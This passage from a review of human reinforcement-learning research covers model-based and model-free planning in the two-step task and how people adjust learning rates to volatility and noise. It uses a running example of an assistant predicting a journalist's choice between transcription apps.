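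High stakes multiply rewards by five. If people weigh the effort of planning against the extra reward it earns, high stakes should increase planning in the redesigned task, where planning has a real advantage, but not in the original task, where it has almost none. If people simply think harder whenever a lot is at stake, planning should increase in both. In the redesigned task, the median weight on planning rose from 0.65 on low-stakes trials to 0.87 on high-stakes ones. In the original task it rose from 0.17 to 0.31, which was not statistically significant, and the effect of stakes differed reliably between the two tasks. These figures come from a model in which every parameter could change with the stakes. Kool, Gershman and Cushman point out that people in both tasks also picked their higher-valued option more consistently when the stakes were high, so those in the original task had noticed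 the stakes and responded to them, but not by planning more.

The null result in the original task is weaker evidence than the direct comparison between the tasks. Weights in the original task varied so widely between people (the middle half ranged from 0 to 0.83 on low-stakes trials) that a modest increase would have been easy to miss. The direct comparison does not require the effect in the original task to have been zero.

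An older paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005), explains switching between strategies differently. It proposes that control goes to whichever system is less uncertain about the values in question. Stored values are unreliable when a person has little experience and improve with practice, while the accuracy of planning is always limited by how much she can compute. This explains why well-practised behaviour becomes habitual, but not the result of the stakes experiment, because multiplying the points by five makes neither system more accurate. Other accounts weigh the benefit of planning against the time it takes, but they require the person to calculate in advance how much planning would improve her choice. Kool and colleagues object that this calculation is itself planning, so she would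 first have to decide whether it was worth doing. Their own proposal avoids this regress by having people learn from experience which strategy is more rewarding, much as they learn which option is.

Under the cost-benefit account, planning in the original task needs an explanation, and Kool and colleagues offer two. People may expect planning to help because it usually does in ordinary life, or the long training on routes may make them think they should use what they were taught. Researchers went on to dispute how much the instructions contribute. The same reasoning might explain why experimenters had found many ways to reduce planning in the original task, such as stress, distraction and long practice, but hardly any way to increase it.

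If people learn from experience when planning is worthwhile, their earlier experience should affect how much they plan later. Held, Lesage and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When models matter*, using the spaceship task with 140 psychology students. For the first 125 trials, the pair of ships on offer stayed the same from one trial to the next 80 per cent of the time for one group, and switched 80 per cent of the time for the other. When the same pair keeps returning, repeating whatever worked last time is nearly as good as planning. When the pairs alternate, the latest reward came from a ship that isn't on offer, so only someone who considers which planet each ship goes to can use it. Simulations confirmed this difference, but it was small. The correlation between planning and earnings was 0.17 when the pairs usually alternated and 0.04 when they usually repeated.

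Both groups then did another 125 trials with an even mixture, without being told about the change or the earlier frequencies. The group used to alternation had a median weight of 0.85, against 0.76 for the group used to repetition (the means were 0.79 and 0.67). It also had a weaker tendency to choose the same ship again regardless of reward. The difference in weights is moderate, about 0.4 standard deviations, and appears only in the fitted model. When Held and colleagues directly compared how often people returned to a planet after a good or bad surprise, the groups did not differ reliably.

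Both medians are about twice the 0.39 of the 2011 study. A model-based weight measured in one task is therefore a poor guide to how much the same person will plan in another. This is a problem for work such as *Dissecting the interplay of model-based control, impulsivity and compulsivity on self-control*, which relates a laboratory weight to self-control in daily life. On the cost-benefit account, an assistant would do better to estimate how much planning would benefit the user in the current situation. If the journalist's two apps nearly always use different engines, and one engine is much worse this month, a notice about engines is worth her attention and she will probably act on it. If both apps use both engines about equally, knowing which engine is better would hardly help her choose between the apps, and the assistant should expect her to choose by her last few transcripts.

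## Disputes over what the two-step task measures

The claim that people mix planning with stored values assumes that a main effect of reward indicates model-free learning and that an interaction between reward and route indicates planning. Both inferences can be wrong. A learner who plans every choice can produce the main effect if she has misunderstood the task, and a learner who knows nothing about the routes can produce the interaction.

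### Stored values that look like planning

In *A note on the analysis of two-stage task results*, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated purely model-free learners on a version of the task with fixed payouts. As in the original, option A led to screen X 70 per cent of the time and option B led to screen Y equally often, but every option on screen X paid 80 per cent of the time and every option on screen Y 20 per cent. The learners showed the interaction that normally identifies a planner.

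Option A now pays off 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 per cent of the time, and option B 38 per cent. A model-free learner discovers this from her rewards alone, and with β = 5 she picks A on about 77 per cent of trials. Of her common-route wins, 93 per cent began with A, because A usually leads to screen X, which pays off more often. Only 45 per cent of her rare-route wins began with A, because most of them happened when she picked B and landed on screen X by luck. If she then stops learning and picks A with probability 0.77 whatever has just happened, she repeats her choice after 73 per cent of common-route wins but only 48 per cent of rare-route wins. After losses the figures are reversed, at 48 per cent for the common route and 73 per cent for the rare one. This is the pattern expected of a planner, but the route has no influence on her choices and, together with the outcome, only indicates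 to the analyst which option she had probably chosen.

Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, found the same effect while adapting the task for animals, which tend to give up on complex strategies that gain them little. In their simulations too, planning gave no advantage in the original task, where both kinds of learner won on 56 per cent of trials. They therefore raised the probability of the common route to 80 per cent, removed the second choice, and alternated blocks in which one screen gave a reward 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent. The planning learner now won on 65 per cent of trials and the model-free learner on 59 per cent, but the model-free learner also showed a clear interaction.

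Akam and colleagues confirmed that analysts can correct for the false interaction by adding a term for the person's tendency to repeat whichever option is actually better at the time. This removed the false interaction completely and reduced the planner's genuine one by about a third. If the payouts drift, the term has to reflect how much better the option is. Feher da Silva and Hare instead add one term for the option the person chose first and another for the screen she reached. They also traced the false interaction in an earlier experiment to payouts that swapped too rarely. It disappeared in their simulations when they raised the chance of a swap from 2 to 20 per cent per trial.

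Design changes can distort a planner's choices too. If every option on both screens pays 80 per cent of the time, a win raises a value of 0.8 by only 0.2α, while a loss lowers it by 0.8α. After a common route, a loss therefore reduces her tendency to repeat her choice much more than a win increases it. After a rare route, a loss increases that tendency much more than a win reduces it. Averaged over wins and losses, she repeats her choice less often after common routes than after rare ones. Feher da Silva and Hare show that a planner's tendency to repeat a choice depends on the route whenever the best payout probabilities on the two screens don't add up to 1.

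The 2011 experiment is largely free of these problems. Akam and colleagues found only a tiny false interaction when they simulated it, because its options had similar payouts and its outcomes were noisy. They judged the interaction harmless for the existing human studies. Everyday software is more like the altered versions, because one option is often better than another for months. If engine X is clearly better all year, a journalist who has never heard of speech engines will appear to plan around them.

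### Rules of thumb that look like planning

The corrected analysis still fails for a learner who uses the last result as a signal. In the task with alternating blocks, a win on screen X makes it likely that screen X is currently the generous one, so A is the better choice next time. A learner can learn this rule without knowing the routes, by treating "won on X", "lost on X", "won on Y" and "lost on Y" as four different situations and storing a value for A and B in each. Akam and colleagues simulated such a learner, and its choices showed a strong interaction with or without the correction. It differs from a planner because its choices depend only on the last trial, while the influence of earlier trials on a planner fades gradually.

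They also simulated a Bayesian observer that assumes one screen gives rewards more often than the other. After every trial, it uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of each arrangement, allowing for a small chance that the two screens have just swapped, and then picks the option that goes with the more likely arrangement. It never calculates an option's value from its routes. It still won about as often as the planner, and the two behaved so similarly that they could be told apart only by fitting both models to the choices. Each model fit its own simulated data best, including in the original task.

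A rule of this kind and a plan lead to different choices once the routes change. If the journalist plans and reads that app A now sends most files to engine Y, she uses that information in her next choice. If she has only learned to open app A whenever engine X has just done well, the notice doesn't change her rule, and she drops it only after it has led to poor results. Akam and colleagues expect such rules mainly in heavily trained animals, but suggest they may also explain why people seem to plan almost automatically after long practice on the original task.

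### Planners with a wrong picture of the task

Researchers can also make the opposite mistake and see model-free learning where there is only planning. In *Model-free or muddled models in the two-stage task?*, a conference poster that preceded their full 2020 study, Feher da Silva and Hare (2018) simulated purely model-based learners with odd ideas about how the task works.

Some of these planners had a learning rate of 0.8 after common routes and 0.2 after rare ones, like someone who dismisses a rare-route result as a fluke. If every value starts at 0.5, a common-route win after choosing A raises the winning option to 0.9 and puts A ahead of B by 0.16. A rare-route win raises it only to 0.6 and puts B ahead by 0.04. With β = 5, this planner repeats A with probability 0.69 after the common-route win and 0.45 after the rare-route win, an average of 0.57. For an ordinary planner with a learning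 rate of 0.5, the probabilities are 0.62 and 0.38, which average 0.50. So only the planner that discounts rare-route results seems, on average, to favor repeating a rewarded choice.

Other simulated planners believed that one of the symbols was unlucky, and that choosing it halved the value of everything that followed. If A is the unlucky symbol, such a planner's preference for B over A is

(0.3 V(X) + 0.7 V(Y)) − ½ (0.7 V(X) + 0.3 V(Y)) = 0.55 V(Y) − 0.05 V(X)

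She mostly chooses B. A common-route win on screen Y strengthens that preference considerably, while a rare-route win on screen X weakens it slightly. Overall, winning makes her more likely to repeat B, as if the reward had reinforced the choice directly.

When Feher da Silva and Hare fitted the standard hybrid model to these simulated choices, it classified both kinds of planner as mixtures of planning and model-free learning, although neither kind stored any value for A or B. A fitted weight below 1 may therefore reflect a false belief about the task.

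### Better instructions, and an attempt to repeat the result

The idea came from an experiment on habits that had gone wrong. In a blog post also titled *Model-free or muddled models in the two stage task?*, Feher da Silva and Hare recount that rewards sometimes made people less likely to repeat a choice, which neither model-free nor model-based learning could explain. They concluded that people had misunderstood the task, and rewrote the instructions as a story in which everything had a cause.

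In the story, the participant is a musician who flies to one of two mountains to play for genies who live in lamps. Each magic carpet is enchanted to fly to a particular mountain, but strong winds there sometimes force it to land on the other one. Genies pay in gold coins if they are in the mood for music, and their moods change slowly. Feher da Silva and Hare also wrote a version with spaceships. Both versions kept the original task's route and payout probabilities, so planning was no more profitable than before. Twenty-four people played the magic-carpet version and 21 played the spaceship version (the poster reverses these two numbers).

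| Task | Median model-based weight | Range of the middle half of participants |
|---|---|---|
| Original task, 2011 | 0.39 | 0.29 to 0.59 |
| Original design, online, 2016 | 0.27 | 0.00 to 0.66 |
| Magic carpet | 0.76 | 0.56 to 0.84 |
| Spaceship | 0.79 | 0.51 to 0.85 |

In both new versions, the interaction between reward and route was about six times as strong as in the 2016 data. The instructions may not account for all of the difference, because the comparison is between separate studies with different participants. Kool and colleagues had also given their online participants a cover story, but only the new instructions gave reasons for the rare routes.

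In the spaceship version, different pictures on the first screen could mean the same thing, so if the remaining reward effect came from model-free learning, it should have been weaker when the next trial showed a different picture. Feher da Silva and Hare found it about equally strong either way, and took this as a sign that participants had a wrong belief about the task. In the 2016 data, by contrast, the reward effect was smaller when the symbols had changed sides on the screen between trials, which suggests that some of those participants had learned something about a position or a key press.

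Researchers at the Autonomous University of Madrid then tried to repeat the magic-carpet result in a preregistered study posted in 2022. They gave 59 students the same task with the same instructions, and another 59 a version in which carpets and lamps always stayed in the same place on the screen. The students in the exact replication behaved like mixed learners. Their average model-based weight was about 0.25 lower than in the original experiment, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.09 to 0.41. The interaction was also clearly weaker, but the main effect of reward did not differ reliably from the original. The evidence that the Madrid students planned less is therefore stronger than the evidence that they relied more on reward.

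The Madrid researchers also repeated the analysis after excluding everyone who gave a wrong answer on the questionnaires about the task. The results hardly changed, which suggests that simple misunderstanding is not the whole explanation. But a questionnaire can reveal only the mistakes its questions cover, so a student could answer correctly where each carpet usually flies and still believe that one of them brings bad luck.

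Fixed positions made the effect of reward somewhat larger, as expected if part of the effect comes from linking a sight to a movement. The evidence is weak, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.039 and no detectable difference in the fitted weight. A further test could use data that Zorowitz and Niv (2023) collected from 149 people who played with fixed positions, changing positions or a mixture of the two.

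### Learning the task without instructions

Software users are rarely taught how the software works. In *Explicit knowledge of task structure is a primary determinant of human model-based action*, Castro-Rodrigues, Akam and colleagues (2022) studied people in a similar position, who were told nothing about how their task worked. The screen showed four circles. Participants pressed a key to choose the upper or lower circle, then the left or right one lit up, and selecting it produced either a coin or nothing. Each first choice led to its usual side 80 per cent of the time. In most blocks, one side produced a coin 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent.

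In the first 300 trials, the 67 healthy volunteers repeated rewarded choices, and whether the route was common or rare had no detectable influence on what they chose. But they took 399 milliseconds on average to press the second key after a common route and 514 after a rare one, so they had evidently learned what to expect before that knowledge affected their choices. After 900 trials, only 10 of the 67 showed reliable evidence of planning.

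The researchers then explained the structure to some of those who were not yet planning. In the next 300 trials, 21 of the 41 people who received the explanation planned, compared with 1 of the 16 who did not. The change was similar in people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, of whom 15 out of 41 began to plan. Most people had learned surprisingly little from experience about a simple structure that a short explanation could convey. Unexpectedly, the explanation also made healthy volunteers more likely to repeat their last choice whatever its outcome, perhaps because they now knew that the better side rarely changed.

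Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues regard the early behaviour as genuinely model-free. They fitted three planners with incorrect beliefs to the choices, and all three did worse than the standard models. They also point out that Feher da Silva and Hare's confused planners still show a strong interaction, which the early behaviour lacked, and that rewards influenced choices from the very first trials, before anyone could have formed an elaborate wrong theory. These are good arguments about people who start with no theory, but, as the researchers acknowledge, they bear only indirectly on the original task, whose participants had received instructions and could have misunderstood them.

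### Habits as sequences of actions

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose an explanation for the reward effect that requires neither stored values nor false beliefs. In their account, habits are chains of actions. A person uses planning to select a chain as a unit, then runs through it without attending to what happens along the way. Someone who presses left, then right, and wins may credit the whole chain. She then tends to repeat it even if the win came by a rare route, because she paid no attention to the route.

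This account predicts that a person running through a chain will press the same second key as last time, even when she faces a different slot machine on which that key has no particular advantage. Dezfouli and Balleine had 15 people play 270 trials in which the keys kept their places, and examined the trials where the machine differed from the previous one. People who had just won and then repeated their first key press were especially likely to repeat the second as well, and they did so faster. A model that stores separate values for each machine does not predict this.

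In *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, Morris and Cushman (2019) pointed out that planning with chains of actions can look like model-free learning only if all rewards look the same. In the original task, the final screen shows money but not the choices that led to it. Morris and Cushman gave each of the four second-stage options its own final screen and a number of points between −5 and 5. A planner who uses chains can then see which option produced the points and work out which chain usually leads to it. The reward effect disappeared in simulations of such planners but persisted in 96 people, even though they also showed the signs of using chains.

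In another experiment, both first options had the same 20 per cent chance of leading to a red screen. Points won there do not help in choosing between the options, so a planner should ignore them. But people were more likely to repeat their first choice after a good result on the red screen. Results there did not make them repeat the chains, so planning appeared to control the chains. Habitual behaviour in this task therefore seems to have at least two sources.

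That conclusion assumes that people believed the instructions, and many did not. Morris and Cushman asked participants afterwards whether they had believed that both options were equally likely to lead to the red screen, and that both choices on that screen paid the same. They excluded 84 people who said no to either question, about 30 per cent of those who had otherwise qualified, even though 87 to 95 per cent of participants had correctly answered each question about where the options led. Some of the remaining 197 may still have felt that an option that had just led to the red screen would do so again, which would make it sensible to repeat that option after a good result.

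Morris and Cushman accept that a planner with a sufficiently strange theory of the task, such as that repeating rewarded choices brings more money, can imitate any model-free learner. They doubt this explanation because people look more model-free when they are distracted or when little is at stake, and a wrong theory takes no less effort to use than a right one. *Rethinking model-based and model-free influences on mental effort and striatal prediction errors* (2023), a follow-up to Feher da Silva and Hare's *Humans primarily use model-based inference in the two-stage task* (2020), challenges this reasoning. It reports that instructions which led to more correct planning reduced mental effort, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people fall back on stored values to avoid the effort of planning. It also identifies flaws in earlier brain-imaging analyses, including the kind that had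 shown a blend of two prediction errors in the ventral striatum, and finds no model-free errors there after correcting them. The dispute is not settled, and Held and colleagues still based their 2025 study on the division between model-based and model-free control.

### A Bayesian model of the same choices

The hybrid model stores a single number for each option, so a person's uncertainty has no place in it. Gijsen, Grundei and Blankenburg (2022), in *Active inference and the two-step task*, tested an alternative that keeps a probability distribution over each payout chance. *Active inference* is a theory from neuroscience in which a person chooses both to get outcomes she prefers and to learn about the world. She favours the action a with the lowest value of

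G(a) = −E[ln p(o | C)] − E[D(new beliefs ‖ present beliefs)]

Here o is the outcome and C is her preferences, so the first term is low for actions likely to bring outcomes she likes. In the second term, D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far an outcome would shift her beliefs, and E averages over the outcomes she expects.

For a Beta observer who begins with every success rate equally plausible, an untried option and one with nine wins and nine losses both have an expected success rate of one half. But a trial of the untried option has an expected information gain of 0.19 nats, compared with 0.02 for the familiar one. The model therefore favours the untried option, while the hybrid model treats the two alike.

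Gijsen and colleagues fitted both models to four data sets with a total of 278 people, including the magic-carpet and spaceship data. Active inference fit two of the data sets better, and the models did about equally well on the other two. In the two that active inference fit better, people planned more and seemed to explore deliberately. Part of its advantage appears to come from learning with probability distributions rather than from curiosity. About half of the participants were sensitive to information gain, and the active inference model did not fully reproduce how they explored.

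Such a model is attractive for an assistant because it includes a degree of certainty. But Gijsen and colleagues tested it only on choices, so its success does not show that its calculated certainty matches what people would report. The model is also given the correct structure of the task, except that it must learn which option usually leads to which screen. A Bayesian observer that misunderstood how options lead to screens would update its beliefs correctly and still make the mistakes of a confused planner.

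### When a wrong belief looks like a habit

The journalist's choice between apps illustrates why this dispute matters for an assistant. App A uses the better engine for most files, so it is worth 0.64 and app B is worth 0.46. But she wrongly believes that app A compresses her recordings, which would halve the chance of a usable transcript. She therefore values app A at only 0.32 and, with β = 5, opens it with probability 0.33. If she knew the truth, she would open it with probability 0.71.

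The user's record of choices fits several explanations. She may be acting on a low stored value from a bad month, or she may dislike app A for reasons unrelated to transcripts. An assistant that assumes she has the facts right will infer a dislike worth 0.32, as though she would give up 32 percentage points of reliability to avoid the app. Any of these models can predict that she will probably open app B tomorrow.

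These explanations predict different results if someone tells her that app A leaves recordings untouched. If a false belief was the cause and she accepts the correction, her probability of opening app A rises to 0.71 at the next interview. It would stay at 0.33 if the cause was a dislike or a low stored value, which only good transcripts from app A can raise. A false belief therefore calls for an explanation, while a reminder or a trial run might be more sensible for a habit.

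A user's reaction to an explanation does not reliably show whether she previously had a wrong idea of how the task works, because an explanation can also supply an idea that was missing. In the experiment by Castro-Rodrigues and colleagues, about half of the uninstructed people began to plan after a briefing, although their earlier choices looked like direct reinforcement rather than planning with a wrong theory. When the routes themselves kept reversing, however, most people found the task too complex, and explaining it did not make them plan more.

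An assistant that has just explained how the apps work should therefore rely less on what it previously learned about the user's choices. If it keeps its old estimate of the user's model-based weight, it will predict the behaviour of someone who has not heard the explanation.

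## Experiments in which the environment changes

Users also have some idea of how long their knowledge will stay accurate. If app A produces a useless transcript after a long good run, the journalist may conclude that the app has got worse if she believes updates arrive every few weeks, but she is more likely to blame a bad recording if she believes the apps hardly ever change. Changing environments are the hardest test of the Bayesian observer because its learning rate should rise when the underlying payoffs change often (high *volatility*) and fall when outcomes merely scatter widely around a steady average (high *noise*). A delta rule with a fixed learning rate can't make either adjustment.

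### Two failures in a row

Suppose that one of the two apps is always good, producing a usable transcript 80 per cent of the time, while the other manages 20 per cent. Before each interview there is a 10 per cent chance that they swap roles. The journalist has just read a reliable test showing that app A was the good one last week, so her belief that it is good now is 0.90. She uses it and the transcript is useless. Bayes' rule gives

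0.90 × 0.2 / (0.90 × 0.2 + 0.10 × 0.8) = 0.69

and allowing for a swap before the next interview gives

0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1 = 0.65

A second failure lowers her belief to 0.36. The table compares her with a delta-rule learner (α = 0.3) who starts with the same expectations. Both choose by the softmax rule with β = 5.

| | Observer: A is the good app | Observer: expects from A | Observer: expects from B | Observer: picks A | Delta rule: expects from A | Delta rule: expects from B | Delta rule: picks A |
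|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.92 |
| One failure | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.78 |
| Two failures | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.63 |

The delta-rule learner rates app A slightly lower than the observer does, but still prefers it because her rating of app B has not changed. The observer has switched to app B, which she hasn't tried, because she treats evidence against one app as evidence for the other. The observer's learning rate for app A has also risen by itself. The first failure moved her expectation by 20 per cent of the prediction error, and the second moved it by 30 per cent.

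A failure lowers the observer's belief more if she expects swaps. After ten good transcripts in a row from app A, an observer who rules out swaps is almost certain that it is the good app, and two failures leave her more than 99.9 per cent sure. If she expects a swap 10 per cent of the time, good transcripts alone never raise her belief above 0.87, and the same two failures lower it to 0.32. Noise makes a failure count less. If the good app succeeded only 60 per cent of the time and the bad one 40 per cent, the first failure in the table would lower her belief from 0.90 to 0.79 instead of 0.65.

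*Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* derives the general form of this update and shows that it is optimal when the chance of a switch is constant. *Early Life Stress Affects Human Decision Making by Increasing Expectations of Volatility* (2026) fits such a model to people's choices to estimate how often each participant expects the better of two boxes to change.

### Learning faster when payoffs change often

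*Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues, 2007) provided direct evidence that people adjust their learning rates to volatility. Eighteen people chose between a blue and a green rectangle on each of 290 trials. In a stable phase of 120 trials, blue was correct 75 per cent of the time. In a volatile phase of 170 trials, the more likely colour was correct 80 per cent of the time, but it switched between blue and green every 30 or 40 trials. Half the participants did the volatile phase first.

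Each colour also showed how many points it would earn if correct. If blue offered 70 points and green 30, a person who wanted the most points should choose blue whenever she thought its chance of being correct was above 30 per cent. Varying the points therefore made choices more informative about beliefs than in an ordinary bandit task.

The researchers compared people with a Bayesian learner that estimated the chance of blue, how fast this chance was changing, and how much that speed could itself change. After the 120 stable trials, the learner assigned a high probability to a stable chance of 0.75. Fifteen trials after the chance dropped to 0.2, it rated both the explanation that nothing had changed and the explanation that blue had become the worse bet as likely.

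When Behrens and colleagues fitted a delta rule to the later part of each phase, people's learning rates were higher in the volatile phase, whichever phase came first. The Bayesian learner's rates were within one standard error of theirs. An experiment in *Discounting Future Reward in an Uncertain World* found average learning rates of 0.39 with no volatility, 0.55 with low volatility and 0.75 with high volatility.

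The Bayesian learner also predicted choices slightly better than the delta rule. It got 87 per cent right, compared with 85 per cent for a delta rule with one learning rate per person and 86 per cent for one with a separate rate in each phase. On difficult trials, where the options' expected values were within five points of each other, it got 76 per cent right, compared with 69 and 73 per cent for the two delta rules. The learner's success is more impressive because it had no fitted learning parameters, although Behrens and colleagues did fit the rule that turned its beliefs into choices.

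Another Bayesian learner assumed sudden jumps instead of gradual drift. The two learners predicted different choices on only 9 of 580 trials, so an assistant could predict this person's choices well without knowing whether she thinks apps decline slowly or break suddenly.

People also bring expectations about volatility to experiments. *Demystifying excessively volatile human learning* describes a general tendency to assume that things change abruptly, even in experiments where nothing does. In *The Impact of Prior Beliefs about Volatility on Adaptive Behavior* (2026), people who wrongly believed that the setting was stable had lower learning rates when the better option switched. The pattern in their choices was less clear, because they tended to start adapting to a switch earlier than people who expected volatility.

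### The hierarchical Gaussian filter

The full Bayesian calculation is slow because it tracks every combination of payoff and volatility. Mathys and colleagues introduced the *hierarchical Gaussian filter*, a fast approximation with parameters that researchers can fit to one person. *Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias*, a 2025 review, illustrates the filter's three levels with a bakery's good and bad pastries. The first level is whether today's pastry is good, the second is how often the pastries are good, and the third is how quickly that frequency changes.

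The filter expresses the second level as log-odds, x₂, so that a value of 0 means a 50 per cent chance. Between outcomes, x₂ drifts with variance

exp(κx₃ + ω)

where x₃ is the volatility at the third level, which drifts too. The parameters ω and κ set a person's basic expectation of change and how strongly the third level affects it. After each outcome, her estimate of x₂ moves by her uncertainty about it times the prediction error. Suppose she thinks a good pastry is a 50 per cent chance, has an uncertainty (variance) of 1, and then gets a good one. If she expects a drift variance of 0.1, her estimate rises to 61 per cent. If she expects a drift variance of 1, it rises to 66 per cent. Larger surprises than she expected also raise her estimate of volatility, so later outcomes count for more.

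The filter is attractive for an assistant because it gives an expectation, an uncertainty and a belief about volatility for each user. But its standard form doesn't estimate noise separately, so it can wrongly treat a run of erratic outcomes as a change in the environment.

### Stating a prediction on every trial

Choices reveal a learning rate only indirectly. Another group of experiments asks people to predict the next outcome as a number or position, so that the learning rate is simply the change in the prediction divided by the prediction error. Nassar, Wilson and colleagues (2010), in *An approximately Bayesian delta-rule model explains the dynamics of belief updating*, pioneered the method and proposed a delta rule whose learning rate changes on every trial. *Catecholaminergic Regulation of Learning Rate in a Dynamic Environment*, a later study in the same line, writes it as

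α = Ω + (1 − Ω)τ

Here Ω is the probability that the average has just jumped to a new value, and τ is the person's relative uncertainty about the current average. If a jump is certain, α is 1 and her estimate resets to the latest outcome. If a jump is impossible, α equals τ, which shrinks as evidence accumulates.

Suppose the journalist counts the errors in each transcript, which can range from 0 to 300, and expects 100. She thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a jump, with every value in the range equally likely, her predictions are typically off by 20, and τ is 0.2. If the next transcript has 110 errors, the probability of a jump is 0.02 and she uses a learning rate of 0.22. If it has 160 errors, the probability is 0.63 and the learning rate is 0.70. If her predictions were typically off by 40, the probability of a jump after 160 errors would be 0.10 and the learning rate would be 0.28.

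People's predictions broadly follow this pattern. In *Consistency within change*, Loosen, Seow and Hauser (2024) analysed 330 people who moved a bucket around a circle to catch particles fired from its centre. The particles landed around an average position, which jumped with a probability of 0.125 on each of 200 trials. After a jump, nearly everyone used a learning rate close to 1, which then fell back within a few trials. Their confidence that they would catch the next particle dropped after a jump and recovered as they saw more particles land in the new place.

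### Telling change from noise

In most of these experiments, change was the only thing that varied much, so people could do well by reacting to any large surprise. Volatility and noise both make outcomes more variable but call for opposite adjustments. Piray and Daw (2024), in *Computational processes of simultaneous learning of stochasticity and volatility in humans*, varied them separately. In their task, an invisible bird drops bags of coins and the participant moves a bucket to catch the next one. The bird wanders between trials (volatility), and wind blows the bags off course (noise). Participants completed four blocks of 50 trials. They knew that each block had a new bird and new wind, but not how much the bird wandered or how strongly the wind affected the bags.

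The table gives the learning rate at which a Kalman filter that knew the true variances would settle in each block.

| | Light wind (variance 16) | Strong wind (variance 64) |
|---|---|---|
| Slow bird (variance 4) | 0.39 | 0.22 |
| Fast bird (variance 49) | 0.79 | 0.57 |

A participant can tell change from noise by comparing the directions of successive errors. If the bird has moved left, the next few bags will also tend to land left of the bucket, so two errors in the same direction suggest change. If a gust carried one bag left and the participant followed it, the next bag will probably land to her right, so two errors in opposite directions suggest noise.

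On average, the 223 participants raised their learning rates when the bird was faster and lowered them when the wind was stronger. A second experiment with 420 people had the same result. Participants also raised their learning rates after two errors in the same direction and lowered them after two in opposite directions. Their rates were generally too high, though, especially when the bird was slow.

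Individual participants differed widely from the averages. In the first experiment, almost 30 per cent used higher learning rates in stronger wind, and 35 per cent used lower ones when the bird was faster. When Piray and Daw classified people with a fitted Kalman filter, only 8 per cent made both mistakes, which suggests that most people who made mistakes had a specific blind spot rather than being generally careless. *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology* (2026) simulates such blind spots. A learner that cannot represent noise interprets gusts as movements of the bird and learns faster in strong wind.

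Two other recent papers did not find that people generally learn more slowly from noisier outcomes. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) had 70 people choose between two shapes that brought both wins and losses of varying size. People learned faster when volatility was high, but noise had no consistent effect, and when volatility was low, more noise made them learn faster. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* (2025) also found no general fall in learning rates with noise, and in some conditions more anxious people reacted to noise as if it were change. In *Environmental uncertainty shapes human effort learning* (2026), people learned how much effort a task would take. Their learning rates fell under higher noise but also under higher volatility, when a Bayesian observer would learn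 faster.

Differences between the tasks may explain some of the disagreement. Piray and Daw told people about both the bird and the wind and measured learning rates from stated predictions, whereas Pulcu and Browning had to infer learning rates from choices. People who expect sudden jumps may also have good reason to learn faster in noisy conditions, because noise produces more of the large errors that look like jumps. In the journalist's case, 160 errors should change her estimate less if transcripts are erratic, but erratic transcripts will produce such surprising counts more often.

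Pulcu and Browning propose instead that people do estimate noise, but crudely. They limited how many levels of volatility and noise a Bayesian observer could distinguish, in the extreme case to just "high" and "low". The cruder observer wrongly attributed some noise to volatility and reproduced the pattern in people's learning rates. On a measure that penalises extra parameters, where lower is better, it scored 235, compared with 246 for a simple delta rule and 281 for a delta rule with separate learning rates in every block.

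### Simpler rules that adapt

A rising learning rate does not require any probabilities. A delta-rule learner could move its learning rate towards the size of the latest surprise:

α ← α + η(|r − Q| − α)

Suppose α is 0.2, η is 0.3 and the journalist expects a usable transcript with probability 0.8. A failure is a surprise of 0.8 and raises her learning rate to 0.38, while a success is a surprise of 0.2 and leaves it at 0.2. This rule would react much like a Bayesian learner to the volatile phase of Behrens and colleagues' experiment, but it learns too quickly when outcomes are pure noise. If an app works exactly half the time, every surprise is about 0.5, so α settles near 0.5. A Bayesian observer who saw that the app was stable would instead learn less and less from each outcome.

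Varying the noise therefore tests the Bayesian account better than varying volatility alone. Piray and Daw tested several simpler rules, including one that raises the learning rate when successive errors are in the same direction. These rules and the hierarchical Gaussian filter all fit worse than a Bayesian model that estimates volatility and noise together. Piray and Daw accept that people may achieve the same result in another way, perhaps even by adjusting a single number. The minority of people who learn faster in strong wind behave much as a surprise-driven rule would.

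A learner can also combine simple rules. *A Mixture of Delta-Rules Approximation to Bayesian Inference in Change-Point Problems* uses the example of a share price that varies around $10 with a variance of 1, then jumps to an average of $20. Before the jump, a delta rule with α = 0.2 typically misestimates the average by about $0.33, but after five days at the new price its estimate is still only about $16.70. With α = 0.8, the estimate reaches $18 after one day but is typically off by about $0.82 while the average is stable. A learner that runs a few delta rules at different speeds and relies on whichever suits current conditions gets most of the advantages of both fast and slow rules, and comes close to full Bayesian inference.

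A similar shortcut works in the example of the two apps. If a delta-rule learner treats a failure of app A as a success for app B, its expectations after two failures of A are 0.36 for A and 0.64 for B, and it switches to B as the Bayesian observer does. In the mouse experiment of Qü and colleagues, a change of this kind closed most of the gap between the two families of models. A user who switches to an untried app may therefore be reasoning about which app is currently good, or may simply have learned that one app gets better when the other gets worse.

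### Imprecise learning

All these models assume that people carry out the update exactly and that any randomness enters when they choose. Charles Findling and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the update itself is imprecise:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q) + ε

where ε is random error that grows with the size of the surprise. They attributed the majority of choices that went against the better-valued option to this learning noise, rather than to deliberate exploration or random choice. In later work they argued that it can even be useful, because large surprises scatter a person's estimates and make her quicker to abandon an outdated one. Learning noise could thus produce some adaptation to volatility without any estimate of volatility. A noisy delta rule of this type was among the models that Piray and Daw found to fit worse in the bird task, so it probably does not explain how people tell change from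 noise.

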